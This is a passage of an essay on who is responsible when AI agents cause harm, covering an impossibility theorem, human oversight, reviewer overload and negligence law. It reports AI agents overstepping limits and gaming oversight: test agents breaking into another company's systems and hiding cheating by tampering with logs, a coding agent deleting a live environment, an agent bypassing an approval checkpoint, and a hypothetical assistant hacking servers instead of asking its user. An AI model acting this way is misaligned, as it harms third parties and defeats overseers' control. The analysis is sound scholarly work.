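Responsibility is even harder to assign when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose the benefits agent splits its work. One sub-agent reads the bank records and labels the insurance payout "incoming payment". Another applies the rules and counts incoming payments as income. A third writes a clear and courteous letter. Each does its part tolerably well, and the error arises in the handover. Clerks doing the same work could each have taken a small share of the blame, and one might have asked what the payment was for. The sub-agents cannot take any of the blame, and no person wrote the instructions that passed between them.

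If one office runs all the agents, the tenant still knows where to complain, and only finding the faulty choice gets harder. But if the sub-agents belong to other companies, she also has to deal with those companies, and each organisation can blame the others. In OpenAI's test, the agents adopted one another's goals, which would make it difficult to tell whose instruction any one of them was following.

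### The Accountability Horizon

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) claims to prove what Matthias and others only argued. It says that above a certain level of autonomy, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can meet four minimal conditions.

The model is a network of people and AI agents, with an arrow from one member to another if the first one's output influences the second. Loops matter most, especially "mixed" loops, which contain at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a diagnostic model feeds a treatment model, a doctor reviews the treatment, and her corrections go back to the diagnostic model. A causal model of the network gives the probability of each type of outcome and shows how those probabilities would change if a member acted differently.

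Each AI agent gets four autonomy scores between 0 and 1, of which the theorem uses two. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent does something outside the range its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the fraction of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains for someone who knows the supervisor's beliefs. Multiplying them gives "compound autonomy". An agent that leaves the approved range 30% of the time and whose beliefs are 85% independent scores 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255. (The other two scores measure how far the agent's goals differ from its supervisor's and how often it contacts other agents unprompted.)

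For each type of outcome, every member of the network, human or artificial, receives a share of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga require four things of the shares:

- **Attributability:** a member can have a share only if its action affects the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** a member's share cannot exceed the probability it could have given to the outcome, knowing what it knew and doing what it did.
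- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one member has a share above some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest mixed loop, and *a* the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a mixed loop. The theorem holds that if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, no division of responsibility can satisfy all four axioms. This threshold is the Accountability Horizon. It is 0.5 for a loop of two members, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. The proof also assumes that each agent's behaviour mixes what a human would approve with a policy of its own, and that the feedback in a loop settles into one stable state. It has three steps:

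1. A mixed loop produces some outcome that depends only on how its members adjust to one another. Nobody outside the loop affects this outcome, so by Attributability nobody outside can have a share.
2. Inside the loop, everyone has to predict agents whose beliefs and actions are partly hidden from them. A lemma caps each member's foresight at 1 − *a*. By the Foreseeability Bound, that is also the largest possible share, so *n* members can carry at most *n*(1 − *a*) between them.
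3. Completeness requires a total of 1. When *a* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, the product *n*(1 − *a*) is less than 1, and some responsibility is left over that nobody may carry.

The proof does not use Non-Vacuity. In one worked example, the smallest loop of traders and trading agents has three members, and the lowest compound autonomy is 0.621. Together the members can carry 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, which is just enough to cover all the responsibility. If the agents' autonomy rises to 0.7, the total falls to 0.9 and 10% of the responsibility has no owner. Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random networks and found no exceptions, but they acknowledge that this tests only the model's internal consistency.

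The Foreseeability Bound is the axiom to reject. Suppose a man fires a single shot towards a distant crowd, believing he has a 10% chance of hitting anyone, and kills someone. Hardly anybody would say he bears only a tenth of the responsibility. Foresight matters to blame because it determines whether he knowingly took an unjustified risk, and if he did, the low probability does not cap his share. Without this axiom the theorem fails, because any member of the loop who made a difference could bear all of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker version that limits the group's total by its pooled foresight, and claim that the impossibility returns at a higher threshold, but they offer little derivation for this.

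Rejecting Completeness has a milder effect. Anyone who agrees with Matthias about the sandstorm already believes that some losses are nobody's responsibility. If the shares only need to add up to 0.5, the threshold for a loop of three rises from about 0.67 to 0.83, and if there is no minimum, the impossibility disappears. Tibebu and Shemtaga think the impossibility would also disappear if Attributability required only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. This seems to be a mistake, because they assume that a member with no effect on an outcome has no foresight of it, so the Foreseeability Bound would still exclude everyone outside the loop.

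The lemma in the second step also looks wrong. It limits how much a member's information reduces the uncertainty about an outcome, then treats this as a limit on a different quantity, how probable the member can think the outcome is. If a trading loop loses money on 95 days out of 100, a trader who knows nothing about the agents can still expect a loss tomorrow with 95% confidence, but with *a* at 0.7, the lemma would cap her foresight at 30%.

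Rare harms cause the opposite problem. If losses occur on one day in 100 and nobody can predict which, three members can together carry only 3% of the responsibility, however little autonomy the agents have. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result by assuming that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1. Without that assumption, their axioms would make it impossible to assign responsibility for almost any rare accident, including accidents that don't involve AI.

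Two features of Tibebu and Shemtaga's model limit its use here even if the proof can be repaired. First, it allows shares of responsibility to go to AI agents, which most people in this debate think cannot bear responsibility. If only people can, then the doctor in the hospital loop, where *a* is 0.175, can carry at most 82.5%, and the shortfall begins far below the supposed horizon. Second, the theorem applies only to loops, in which people and agents keep adjusting to each other, so it has little bearing on work that nobody watches. The benefits office gives its instruction in the evening and nobody responds until morning, so there is no mixed loop that night, and the arrangement would count as governable under the model at any level of autonomy.

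Part of the analysis probably still holds. In a feedback loop, individual contributions do not add up neatly to the whole effect, so asking what fraction each member caused may have no good answer. The analysis also extends the cap on foresight to one agent predicting another. If this is sound, putting an AI supervisor over an AI agent does not by itself supply the foresight that the human lacked.

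### Denying the gap, or moving the blame

The most direct denial comes from the philosopher Daniel Tigard, whose *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) rejects the assumption that technology has created a responsibility gap. Pessimists, who want to cut back or ban AI systems, and optimists, who hope to bridge the gap, both make this assumption. In *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, an interview with Danaher for Philosophical Disquisitions, Tigard explained that responsibility can mean attributing actions to people, demanding answers from them or holding them to account.

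The strongest reply is that some of these practices have never required perfect foresight and control. The tenant can reasonably expect the clerk to find out what happened, apologise and restore the payments, even if the clerk did nothing wrong. The office can correct the agent or withdraw it. People regularly take responsibility in this way for things they did not foresee, such as a colleague's error or a window their child broke, and they can do the same for an AI system's mistakes.

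This closes much of the moral accountability gap, provided that someone can find out enough to give a true answer. It also helps with active responsibility, because people who expect to have to put things right have a reason to take care. It does less for public accountability, since even a willing clerk cannot disclose the supplier's settings. Matthias could accept all of this and reply that his question was whom it is fair to blame. Tigard seems right that blameless harm did not begin with technology, but the culpability gap remains.

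Others would accept that gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that society tolerates some bridge collapses when everyone took all reasonable precautions. Under this argument, we could treat AI failures the same way if AI lowers the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person small and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while people disagree about what it means for AI. They also worry about letting engineers settle that question. Both objections seem fair, but they are stronger reasons not to use the comparison today than to reject the principle.

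A better answer to Matthias is that someone decided to release the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be culpable when it unlawfully kills civilians, and so can a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. Failing to foresee the particular harm is a poor excuse for someone who knew the system was unpredictable. This also answers Sparrow's worry about the officer, who did control the decision to send the weapon.

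Matthias conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning, but added that there might not have been a safe alternative. That defence is plausible for a Mars rover, which cannot wait 20 minutes for advice at every rock, but it is much weaker for office work. The council could have held the letters until a clerk had looked at the cancellations, which would have delayed them by a day. When such an easy precaution is available, the decision to do without it is a human decision that we can criticise like any other, as with OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July.

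This reply closes much of the culpability gap, and it gives managers a reason to take their active responsibility seriously. But if the office had tested the agent, held back the risky letters and still missed one, nobody could be blamed for a careless release, and the error would again be a blameless accident. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find the reply more controversial for technology developers, who have less power over managerial decisions. The reply also leaves the tenant and the councillors without an explanation of how the agent reached its result.

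In *The accountability vacuum*, an essay for the Association for Computing Machinery's *AI Matters*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that the word "autonomous" obscures who is responsible. Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step. Philosophers in Kant's tradition use it for a being that can give itself moral law, which is what makes it responsible. No current AI system is autonomous in Kant's sense. When a company explains a failure by the system's "autonomous behaviour", it uses the moral meaning to describe a technical fact, and leaves out the people who trained the system, set its permissions and approved its use. Air Canada made a similar argument when it called its chatbot a separate legal entity, which a tribunal rejected.

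Their best example involves Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025 it was supposed to repair a defect in a service that shows customers their costs. Instead it deleted and rebuilt the live environment, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon required two people to approve such changes when human engineers made them. It had chosen not to apply the rule to AI agents, or had at least neglected to, and the phrase "autonomous agent" makes this easy to overlook.

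Amazon, however, called the outage "user error", because the engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani also criticise this, because the engineer had no way to interrupt the agent. Both complaints can be right, but together they show that finding a human choice is only the first step. One still has to ask, as Matthias does, who made the choice, what they knew and whether they could have chosen better.

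The essay offers a good rule for explanations: an incident report that mentions autonomous behaviour should also name the human decisions that made it possible. A council that followed this rule could tell the tenant and the committee who had let the agent stop payments without a check. That would narrow both accountability gaps and remind whoever sets the permissions next time that the job is theirs. The rule closes the culpability gap only where one of those decisions was careless. Medsker and Virmani do not claim otherwise, and they say that responsibility for such failures can be "everyone's and no one's".

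Matthias now seems to see the problem partly as one of power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that to close the gap, society would have to take on technology giants such as Google and Apple, as well as rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". That assumes the company still exists. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) imagines an agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and does harm years after its owner has died. The replies that look for an earlier human choice have the least to offer in such a case.

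## The claim that a human supervisor should answer

If nobody could have known what an agent was doing and stopped it, an obvious remedy is to put someone in that position before the work starts. Supporters propose two kinds of supervisor. One is a reviewer, who approves the agent's actions or monitors them as they happen. The other is a senior manager, who may never look at individual actions but answers for the decision to use the agent, its permissions and the checks on its work.

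The case for requiring a person to answer starts from the principle that whoever answers should have both knowledge and control. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) argue that a generative model cannot meet this condition, but a person can if the system's design preserves their authority and understanding.

There are also practical reasons to make a human supervisor answerable. A tenant whose housing benefit stops can question a caseworker, and a caseworker who expects questions has a reason to read the letter before it goes out. A company with a named supervisor also can't as easily blame a failure on "autonomous behaviour". National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* proposes financial regulation as a model, because it has long required firms to name supervisors for their automated systems. But the article also notes that most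 rules on AI assume a human can observe, evaluate and intervene, and says this is unlikely to remain true for much longer.

### Meaningful human control

Putting a person's name on a form does not give that person control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted to rule out a soldier who presses a button whenever a prompt appears on a screen. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the idea into a general theory with two conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises these as "tracking", which means that the system's behaviour responds to human reasons, and "tracing", which means that the behaviour can be traced back to a human who understood it and could influence it.

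The benefits agent failed on both tracking and tracing. The office wanted to stop payments to people who were no longer entitled to them, and an agent that tracked this aim would have set the insurance payout aside or asked about it. Tracing failed because the clerk knew the benefit rules but not how the agent applied them, the supplier knew the agent but not the claims, and the manager thought checking was the supplier's job. The council would have had to find or train one person who knew enough about both the agent and the claims and could change the settings.

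Neither condition requires anyone to watch the agent. An agent satisfies tracking if it reliably follows the office's reasons, and the person who satisfies tracing may have done the important work months earlier. A reviewer who approves everything helps satisfy neither. The theory therefore suits unsupervised work better than its name suggests, and it gives more weight to managers and designers than to reviewers. Its weak point is that the people involved may have conflicting reasons. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent that wiped its email setup was responding to a visitor's reasons at the expense of its owner's.

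### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess credit or decide on public benefits. A benefits agent like the council's would probably count as high-risk in the EU, but an agent that fixes bugs generally would not.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed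 them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Neither article makes the human supervisor personally liable. The Act requires companies to have one, but the companies owe the duties and pay the fines. It therefore supports the view that a person should supervise much more strongly than the view that this person should answer for the result.

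Singapore's framework for agentic AI is only guidance. IMDA published it in January 2026 and updated it to version 1.5 on 20 May. The update added practices and case studies on automation bias, multi-agent systems and third-party agents, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Under one of the framework's four parts, companies should make humans "meaningfully accountable". According to Mondaq, this means a company should divide responsibilities among its decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity staff, set outside suppliers' responsibilities by contract, and define checkpoints that require a person's approval.

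IMDA warns of over-trust in a system "that has performed reliably in the past", as Computer Weekly quotes it. IMDA's framework also recommends giving each agent an identity tied to a user or to a supervising agent. Tying it to a supervising agent seems risky, because there may be a long chain of agents before anyone who can answer for the agent's actions.

British financial regulation has the clearest version of the senior manager's duty. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but only after showing that the manager did not take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position.

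A case that did not involve AI shows how a supervisor can be held accountable. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' data to a new IT platform, and many customers lost access to their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure that the supplier was ready. Abarca could answer for how he had checked the supplier's assurances without having written or read any of the code, and a manager who buys an AI agent is in much the same position.

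Such a regime would have required OpenAI to name, before July, someone responsible for its agent tests. OpenAI said that the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July were unaware of the warning signs or misread them, but the regulator could still have asked what the named person had done to make sure that such news reached the right people. However, a fine goes to the authorities and does not help the victim, and a manager who took all reasonable steps is not penalised even if the harm was serious.

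Outside finance, people who want someone to answer for what an AI system does usually have to pursue the company. Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, but an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued the company in California on 29 September, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and has not asked for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

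### Whether reviewers catch the errors

It would be unfair to hold a reviewer responsible for errors that even an attentive person would miss. The recent evidence is limited and mostly concerns AI advice rather than agents, but it suggests that such errors are common.

In a randomised trial in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with the help of ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against about 85% for the doctors who saw unaltered recommendations. All 44 doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial was small, but it casts doubt on the idea that training alone makes someone a reliable reviewer.

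A reviewer can apparently do some checking and still become more confident in a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested people who knew that the AI they were judging was usually but not always right. In one of its two studies, participants became more confident in the AI's answers after doing their own research online, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, seeing arguments for both possible answers helped people when the AI was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

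*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results from debt cases in which a court may rule for the creditor because the debtor never responded. Someone still has to check whether the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. An AI assistant that cited its evidence raised the reviewers' accuracy by 6%, cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter, and reduced their errors in checking the balance of the debt by 62%. But these reviewers had a short list of definite questions and documents that contained the answers, which people reviewing a night of an agent's work often lack.

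The problem is much older than language models. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. Those whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system varied in reliability caught about four-fifths. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with an automated aid checked the other instruments less in a simulated flight task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. The 1993 result is the most troubling for the supervision of agents, because a steady record of good work seems to make people stop checking.

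### How much one person can review

Suppose the benefits office increases the overnight run to 2,000 claims, and one caseworker has to approve every decision the next day. If she works eight hours without a break, she has 14.4 seconds for each decision. She can perhaps skim the letter in that time, but she cannot open the bank records and ask what a payment was for. If each review took five minutes, the office would need 21 caseworkers.

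If 2% of the decisions are wrong, she will see 49 correct ones for every error. Suppose she catches a third of the errors, as people did in the 1993 study when their system's reliability stayed constant. Then about 27 of the 40 tenants with a wrong decision would still get a letter that a named person had approved.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how rapid growth in output affected review among 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave the engineers a year to double the number of code changes each of them merged. They came close in the tenth month, by which time the company labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-authored.

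By then, the total volume of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 while the pool of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of changes on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

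An approval without comment may still follow a careful reading. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise. The author of an AI-authored change was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same repository in the two weeks after the change went in. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that such measures miss many defects. So the company may have lost little by reviewing less. The result is worse for accountability, because about half of the changes carry the name of an approver who left no evidence of judgement.

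*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for the same pattern in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of the AI-written ones. That gap disappears when weighting the figures by contributor, so it probably reflects the habits of a few prolific people. Among "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents cannot explain all of the difference.

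Many companies still supervise their agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. It is reasonable to hold a human reviewer accountable for work like that.

The AI companies' own tests and research are at the other extreme. The figures on the Hugging Face case that METR's Chris Painter gave the US Senate in September support his warning about the limits of human supervision. According to Liu, OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test, and some 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. One person spending 14.4 seconds on each would need 35 working days to look at them all, but the break-in lasted three days.

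More staff would not entirely solve this. Painter said that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. At the same hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, said that researchers had seen a model reason in a way people could not fully understand. He knew of no reliable technical fix. Even METR's investigators, who came in afterwards and had only this one job, had some 1,300 transcripts in front of them and gave much of the reading to AI. They spent about $400,000 on it, according to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

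Agents inside these companies often have permissions comparable to those of employees. METR knows of no company that imposes strict human oversight on these agents, according to the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

### The moral crumple zone

A company could name a reviewer anyway, and might find this convenient. A car's crumple zone gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over. But this protects the technology and the company behind it rather than people.

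One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made mistakes, but an account that blames only them leaves out the aircraft's design. The aircraft did most of the flying itself, so its pilots got little practice, and it handed control back to them when something went wrong.

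A 2018 case shows how hard the idea can be to apply. An Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, and not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. American accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. They also criticised Uber's poor safety culture and weak supervision of its drivers. Vasquez was partly to blame because she could have done her job, but Uber had designed a test that relied on a person staying alert while almost nothing happened.

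The caseworker with 14.4 seconds per decision has a much better excuse, because she could not have done the job properly. If the council points to her approval when the tenant complains, she is a crumple zone in Elish's sense. The Amazon engineer whose "user error" the company blamed for the Kiro outage was probably one too, if it is true that the engineer had no way to interrupt the agent. A useful test is to ask what the supervisor would have had to do to prevent the harm, and whether they had been given the time, information and authority to do it.

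The best argument for the second version of the claim is that senior managers are less exposed to this injustice, since they can usually hire reviewers, slow the work down or cancel it. A middle manager who has the title but not the budget could still become a crumple zone.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, makes a more general criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found two problems. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies require. In an experiment he ran with Yiling Chen in 2019, participants who saw a risk score alongside a defendant's case file made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and they could not reliably tell when the score was wrong. Second, the policies do harm because they make the use of faulty algorithms seem legitimate.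 An agency can reassure the public that a human has the final say, and the agency and the algorithm's supplier can blame that person when something fails.

Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review that case and reject it. Few of the arrangements described here would meet this standard today. Article 14 also falls short, because it requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the doctors in Qazi's trial had learned to be critical of AI output and still did worse.

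Green's argument against a blanket requirement for oversight seems right. It is weaker against oversight that somebody has tested and found to work, which he would accept himself.

### Saving review for the decisions that matter

Most of these objections concern people who have to check too much. Defenders of human supervision can reply that a person should approve only high-stakes or irreversible actions. In the benefits office, that might mean every decision to stop a payment. If 100 of the 2,000 decisions do so, the caseworker has almost five minutes for each, which is enough to ask about an odd payment. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, similarly recommends fewer requests for approval, a short list of actions that always need a person, and a second check by a different system. He relays the observation that people simply approve after about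 20 requests.

Somebody has to draw up that list, which is difficult because whether an action is reversible depends on the people it affects as well as on the software. The office can repay a benefit it stopped by mistake, but if the tenant has lost her flat in the meantime, the repayment will not bring it back. A company can sometimes arrange for an action to be reversible. The firm in IMDA's example secured a right to cancel its agents' purchases within a week.

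The agent also has to be unable to bypass the checkpoint. In the bug-fixing case, the company had chosen a sensible point for human approval, but the agent found a way around it. A rule in the agent's instructions is too weak to prevent this, so the company has to withhold access until a person grants it.

Software can choose cases by type fairly easily, since it can recognise a payment or a deletion, but picking out the ordinary cases that the agent gets wrong is much harder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second system's errors were easier to find. Even at the lower rate, the caseworker would have to review 592 of her 2,000 decisions, at 49 seconds each, and about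 a quarter of the results would still be unreliable.

The request must then reach the right person, with enough information to judge it. The researcher in *Agents of Chaos* approved the email reset twice, although the mailbox was not hers. An approval screen should show what will be lost and who owns it. It should also show the evidence, as the assistant in the debt cases did. Reviewers also need permission to refuse requests and delay the work. If their managers measure them by the number of cases they clear, they will learn to approve requests.

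Neely asks how an organisation would know whether the person who approved an action had read the request. It could mix in decisions known to be wrong and count how many the reviewer stops. The office could then reduce her load until she stops most of them, and if no realistic load achieves that, it should not rely on her approval. Such tests would also produce the kind of evidence Green asks for. They would protect the caseworker too, because the office would learn from a poor result that the task was impossible before anyone blamed her for failing.

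The caseworker cannot answer for the 1,900 letters that go out unread, so the manager who decided that nobody needed to read them has to take responsibility. The same holds on a far larger scale at Anthropic, where automated monitors do almost all the checking. Whoever sets the monitors' thresholds has much more influence over what goes wrong than the people who read the few cases the monitors pass on.

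## The claim that existing law already finds someone liable

Someone can accept responsibility for what an AI agent does without paying for the damage. A company whose systems an agent has broken into therefore needs a claim that a court will enforce. Many lawyers think existing law usually provides one, because its rules on contracts and negligence apply whatever tools people use.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, took this view in a legal statement on 7 July 2026. The statement covers unintentional harm under the law on claims between private parties in England and Wales. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the statement's conclusion that there is "no conceptual reason why the law of negligence cannot be applied" to AI failures. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*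 (2026) reports that the taskforce sees no need for a separate liability regime for AI.

Most of Singapore's working group agreed that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, though it might need some adapting. IMDA lists members from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which have an interest in avoiding new kinds of liability. However, the members did not speak for their employers, and the group acknowledged that some claims would probably fail.

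Neither document binds a court. But English judges have adopted the UKJT's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified*), so lawyers will probably rely on this one too.

### Negligence without a wrongdoer

Contract is the simpler part. Companies can agree in advance what an agent may do and who pays if it goes wrong, and courts will generally enforce the agreement between them. Someone outside the agreement usually has to rely on negligence, and must show four things:

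1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. In Singapore, this requires foreseeable harm, a close enough relationship between the two ("proximity"), and no policy reason against a duty.
2. The defendant breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have taken.
3. The breach caused the claimant's loss.
4. The loss is not too remote, which generally means that a reasonable person could have foreseen that type of harm.

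The claimant also has to prove how large the loss was.

All of this concerns what people did, which makes an AI agent different from an employee. If a clerk at a haulage firm carelessly sends out the wrong loading instructions and a load falls on a passer-by, the clerk has committed a wrong. Under the rule of vicarious liability, the law can make the firm pay for that wrong even if the firm itself was not careless. Suppose an AI agent sends the instructions instead. The UKJT says there can be no vicarious liability for an AI, because the rule requires another legal person who is liable in the first place. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI.

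The passer-by therefore has to show that someone was careless in choosing, setting up or checking the agent. If nobody was, the passer-by loses a claim they could have brought if a clerk had done the work. This seems the most serious weakness in the view that existing law suffices, because it affects routine work and not just bizarre accidents.

The UKJT's final statement partly repairs the claim by pointing to "non-delegable" duties, which stay with the party that owes them no matter who does the work. Mishcon de Reya gives two examples, an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital would probably be liable if an AI harmed its patients, even if the hospital had used the AI carefully. However, these duties depend on a special relationship, which a firm doesn't have with a passer-by.

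The law of agency also fits AI agents poorly. In law, an agent is a person authorised to deal with others on behalf of someone else, the principal. A purchasing manager who signs an order within her authority binds her company. If she exceeds her authority, the order may not bind the company, but the supplier can sometimes sue her instead. If an AI agent exceeds its authority and the company is not bound, the supplier has nobody to sue instead. IMDA says that members briefly considered whether a deployer had in effect authorised its agent's actions, then chose to focus on contract and negligence.

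That leaves the companies and people behind the agent. According to Pinsent Masons, the UKJT thinks that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously. But Legal IT Insider reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. Both can be true if the UKJT mainly means whoever built the particular agent, which IMDA calls the system provider. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* also expects negligence claims to fall more often on application developers and deployers, unless a contract moves the risk.

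The statement's section on defamation could discourage companies from checking an agent's work. The UKJT asks whether a company "participated in, or authorised" the publication, and a company that reviews the AI's output first is more likely to be found to have done so. But skipping the review doesn't by itself protect a company, because deliberately using AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business also points towards liability.

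### Alice's assistant

IMDA applies the law of negligence to a hypothetical case. Alice uses an AI personal assistant that can operate a web browser. She has given it a link to a document, stored by a cloud company, that contains her name, phone number and credit card details. Each time she sets a task, she tells the assistant to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact.

Alice asks the assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The cloud company's service is down for maintenance, so the assistant can't open the document and hacks into the company's servers to get it. The hack causes more downtime and exposes other people's documents, and identity thieves use the leaked data to steal money from some of those people. The assistant's written reasoning indicates that it considered the hack high-impact and would normally have consulted Alice,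 but expected her to be asleep and the class to fill up.

The cloud company and the people whose data leaked want compensation. They could seek it from the model developer, the system provider that built and sold the assistant, or Alice. They could also seek it from the browser tool's maker, but the tool worked as intended, so they would have to argue that it should have included extra safeguards.

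The claims could fail at the first step, because a duty of care requires proximity. The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of these actors could foreseeably harm the cloud company and the others. But the system provider has no particular relationship with people who happened to store files on the same servers. If it owes them a duty, it may owe one to everybody, and courts are reluctant to go that far. The claimants could reply that developers and providers intend their products for large-scale use and routinely fix security flaws after release. Some members added that control creates proximity, since whoever decides what the agent can do ought to have its potential victims in mind.

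Both arguments are stronger against the provider than against Alice, who controls very little. The cloud company might find it easier to sue her for breach of contract, if her agreement with it forbids this kind of access. People who lost only money face another obstacle in English law, which rarely allows them to claim in negligence unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards them.

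If there is a duty, the next question is what reasonable care required. The table's middle column draws on the group's suggestions, and its last column gives the defence each party would probably raise.

| Defendant | What reasonable care might have required | Probable defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts; telling others where this training falls short | It tested for general risks and could not anticipate every use |
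| System provider | Testing whether the assistant obeys instructions and stays within the law; building in features for human approval | Its tests were adequate by the standards of the time, and it warned users |
| Alice | Telling the assistant to ask first; watching it work | She gave the instruction every time, and constant watching would defeat the purpose of an assistant |

Alice has the best defence. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and such a user could hardly do more than she did. The system provider has the weakest defence, at least if it relied on her prompt to make the model ask for approval, because it could have designed the software to block risky actions until she agreed. The developer's defence depends on what it knew. If its tests had shown that the model ignored such instructions under time pressure, failing to tell the provider would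 look careless.

But there is no settled standard for any of them, so a court would have to decide how much testing and how many safeguards were reasonable. Mishcon de Reya expects guidance from professional bodies to influence courts, and Britain's Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has already published some. The UKJT also warns that professionals could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

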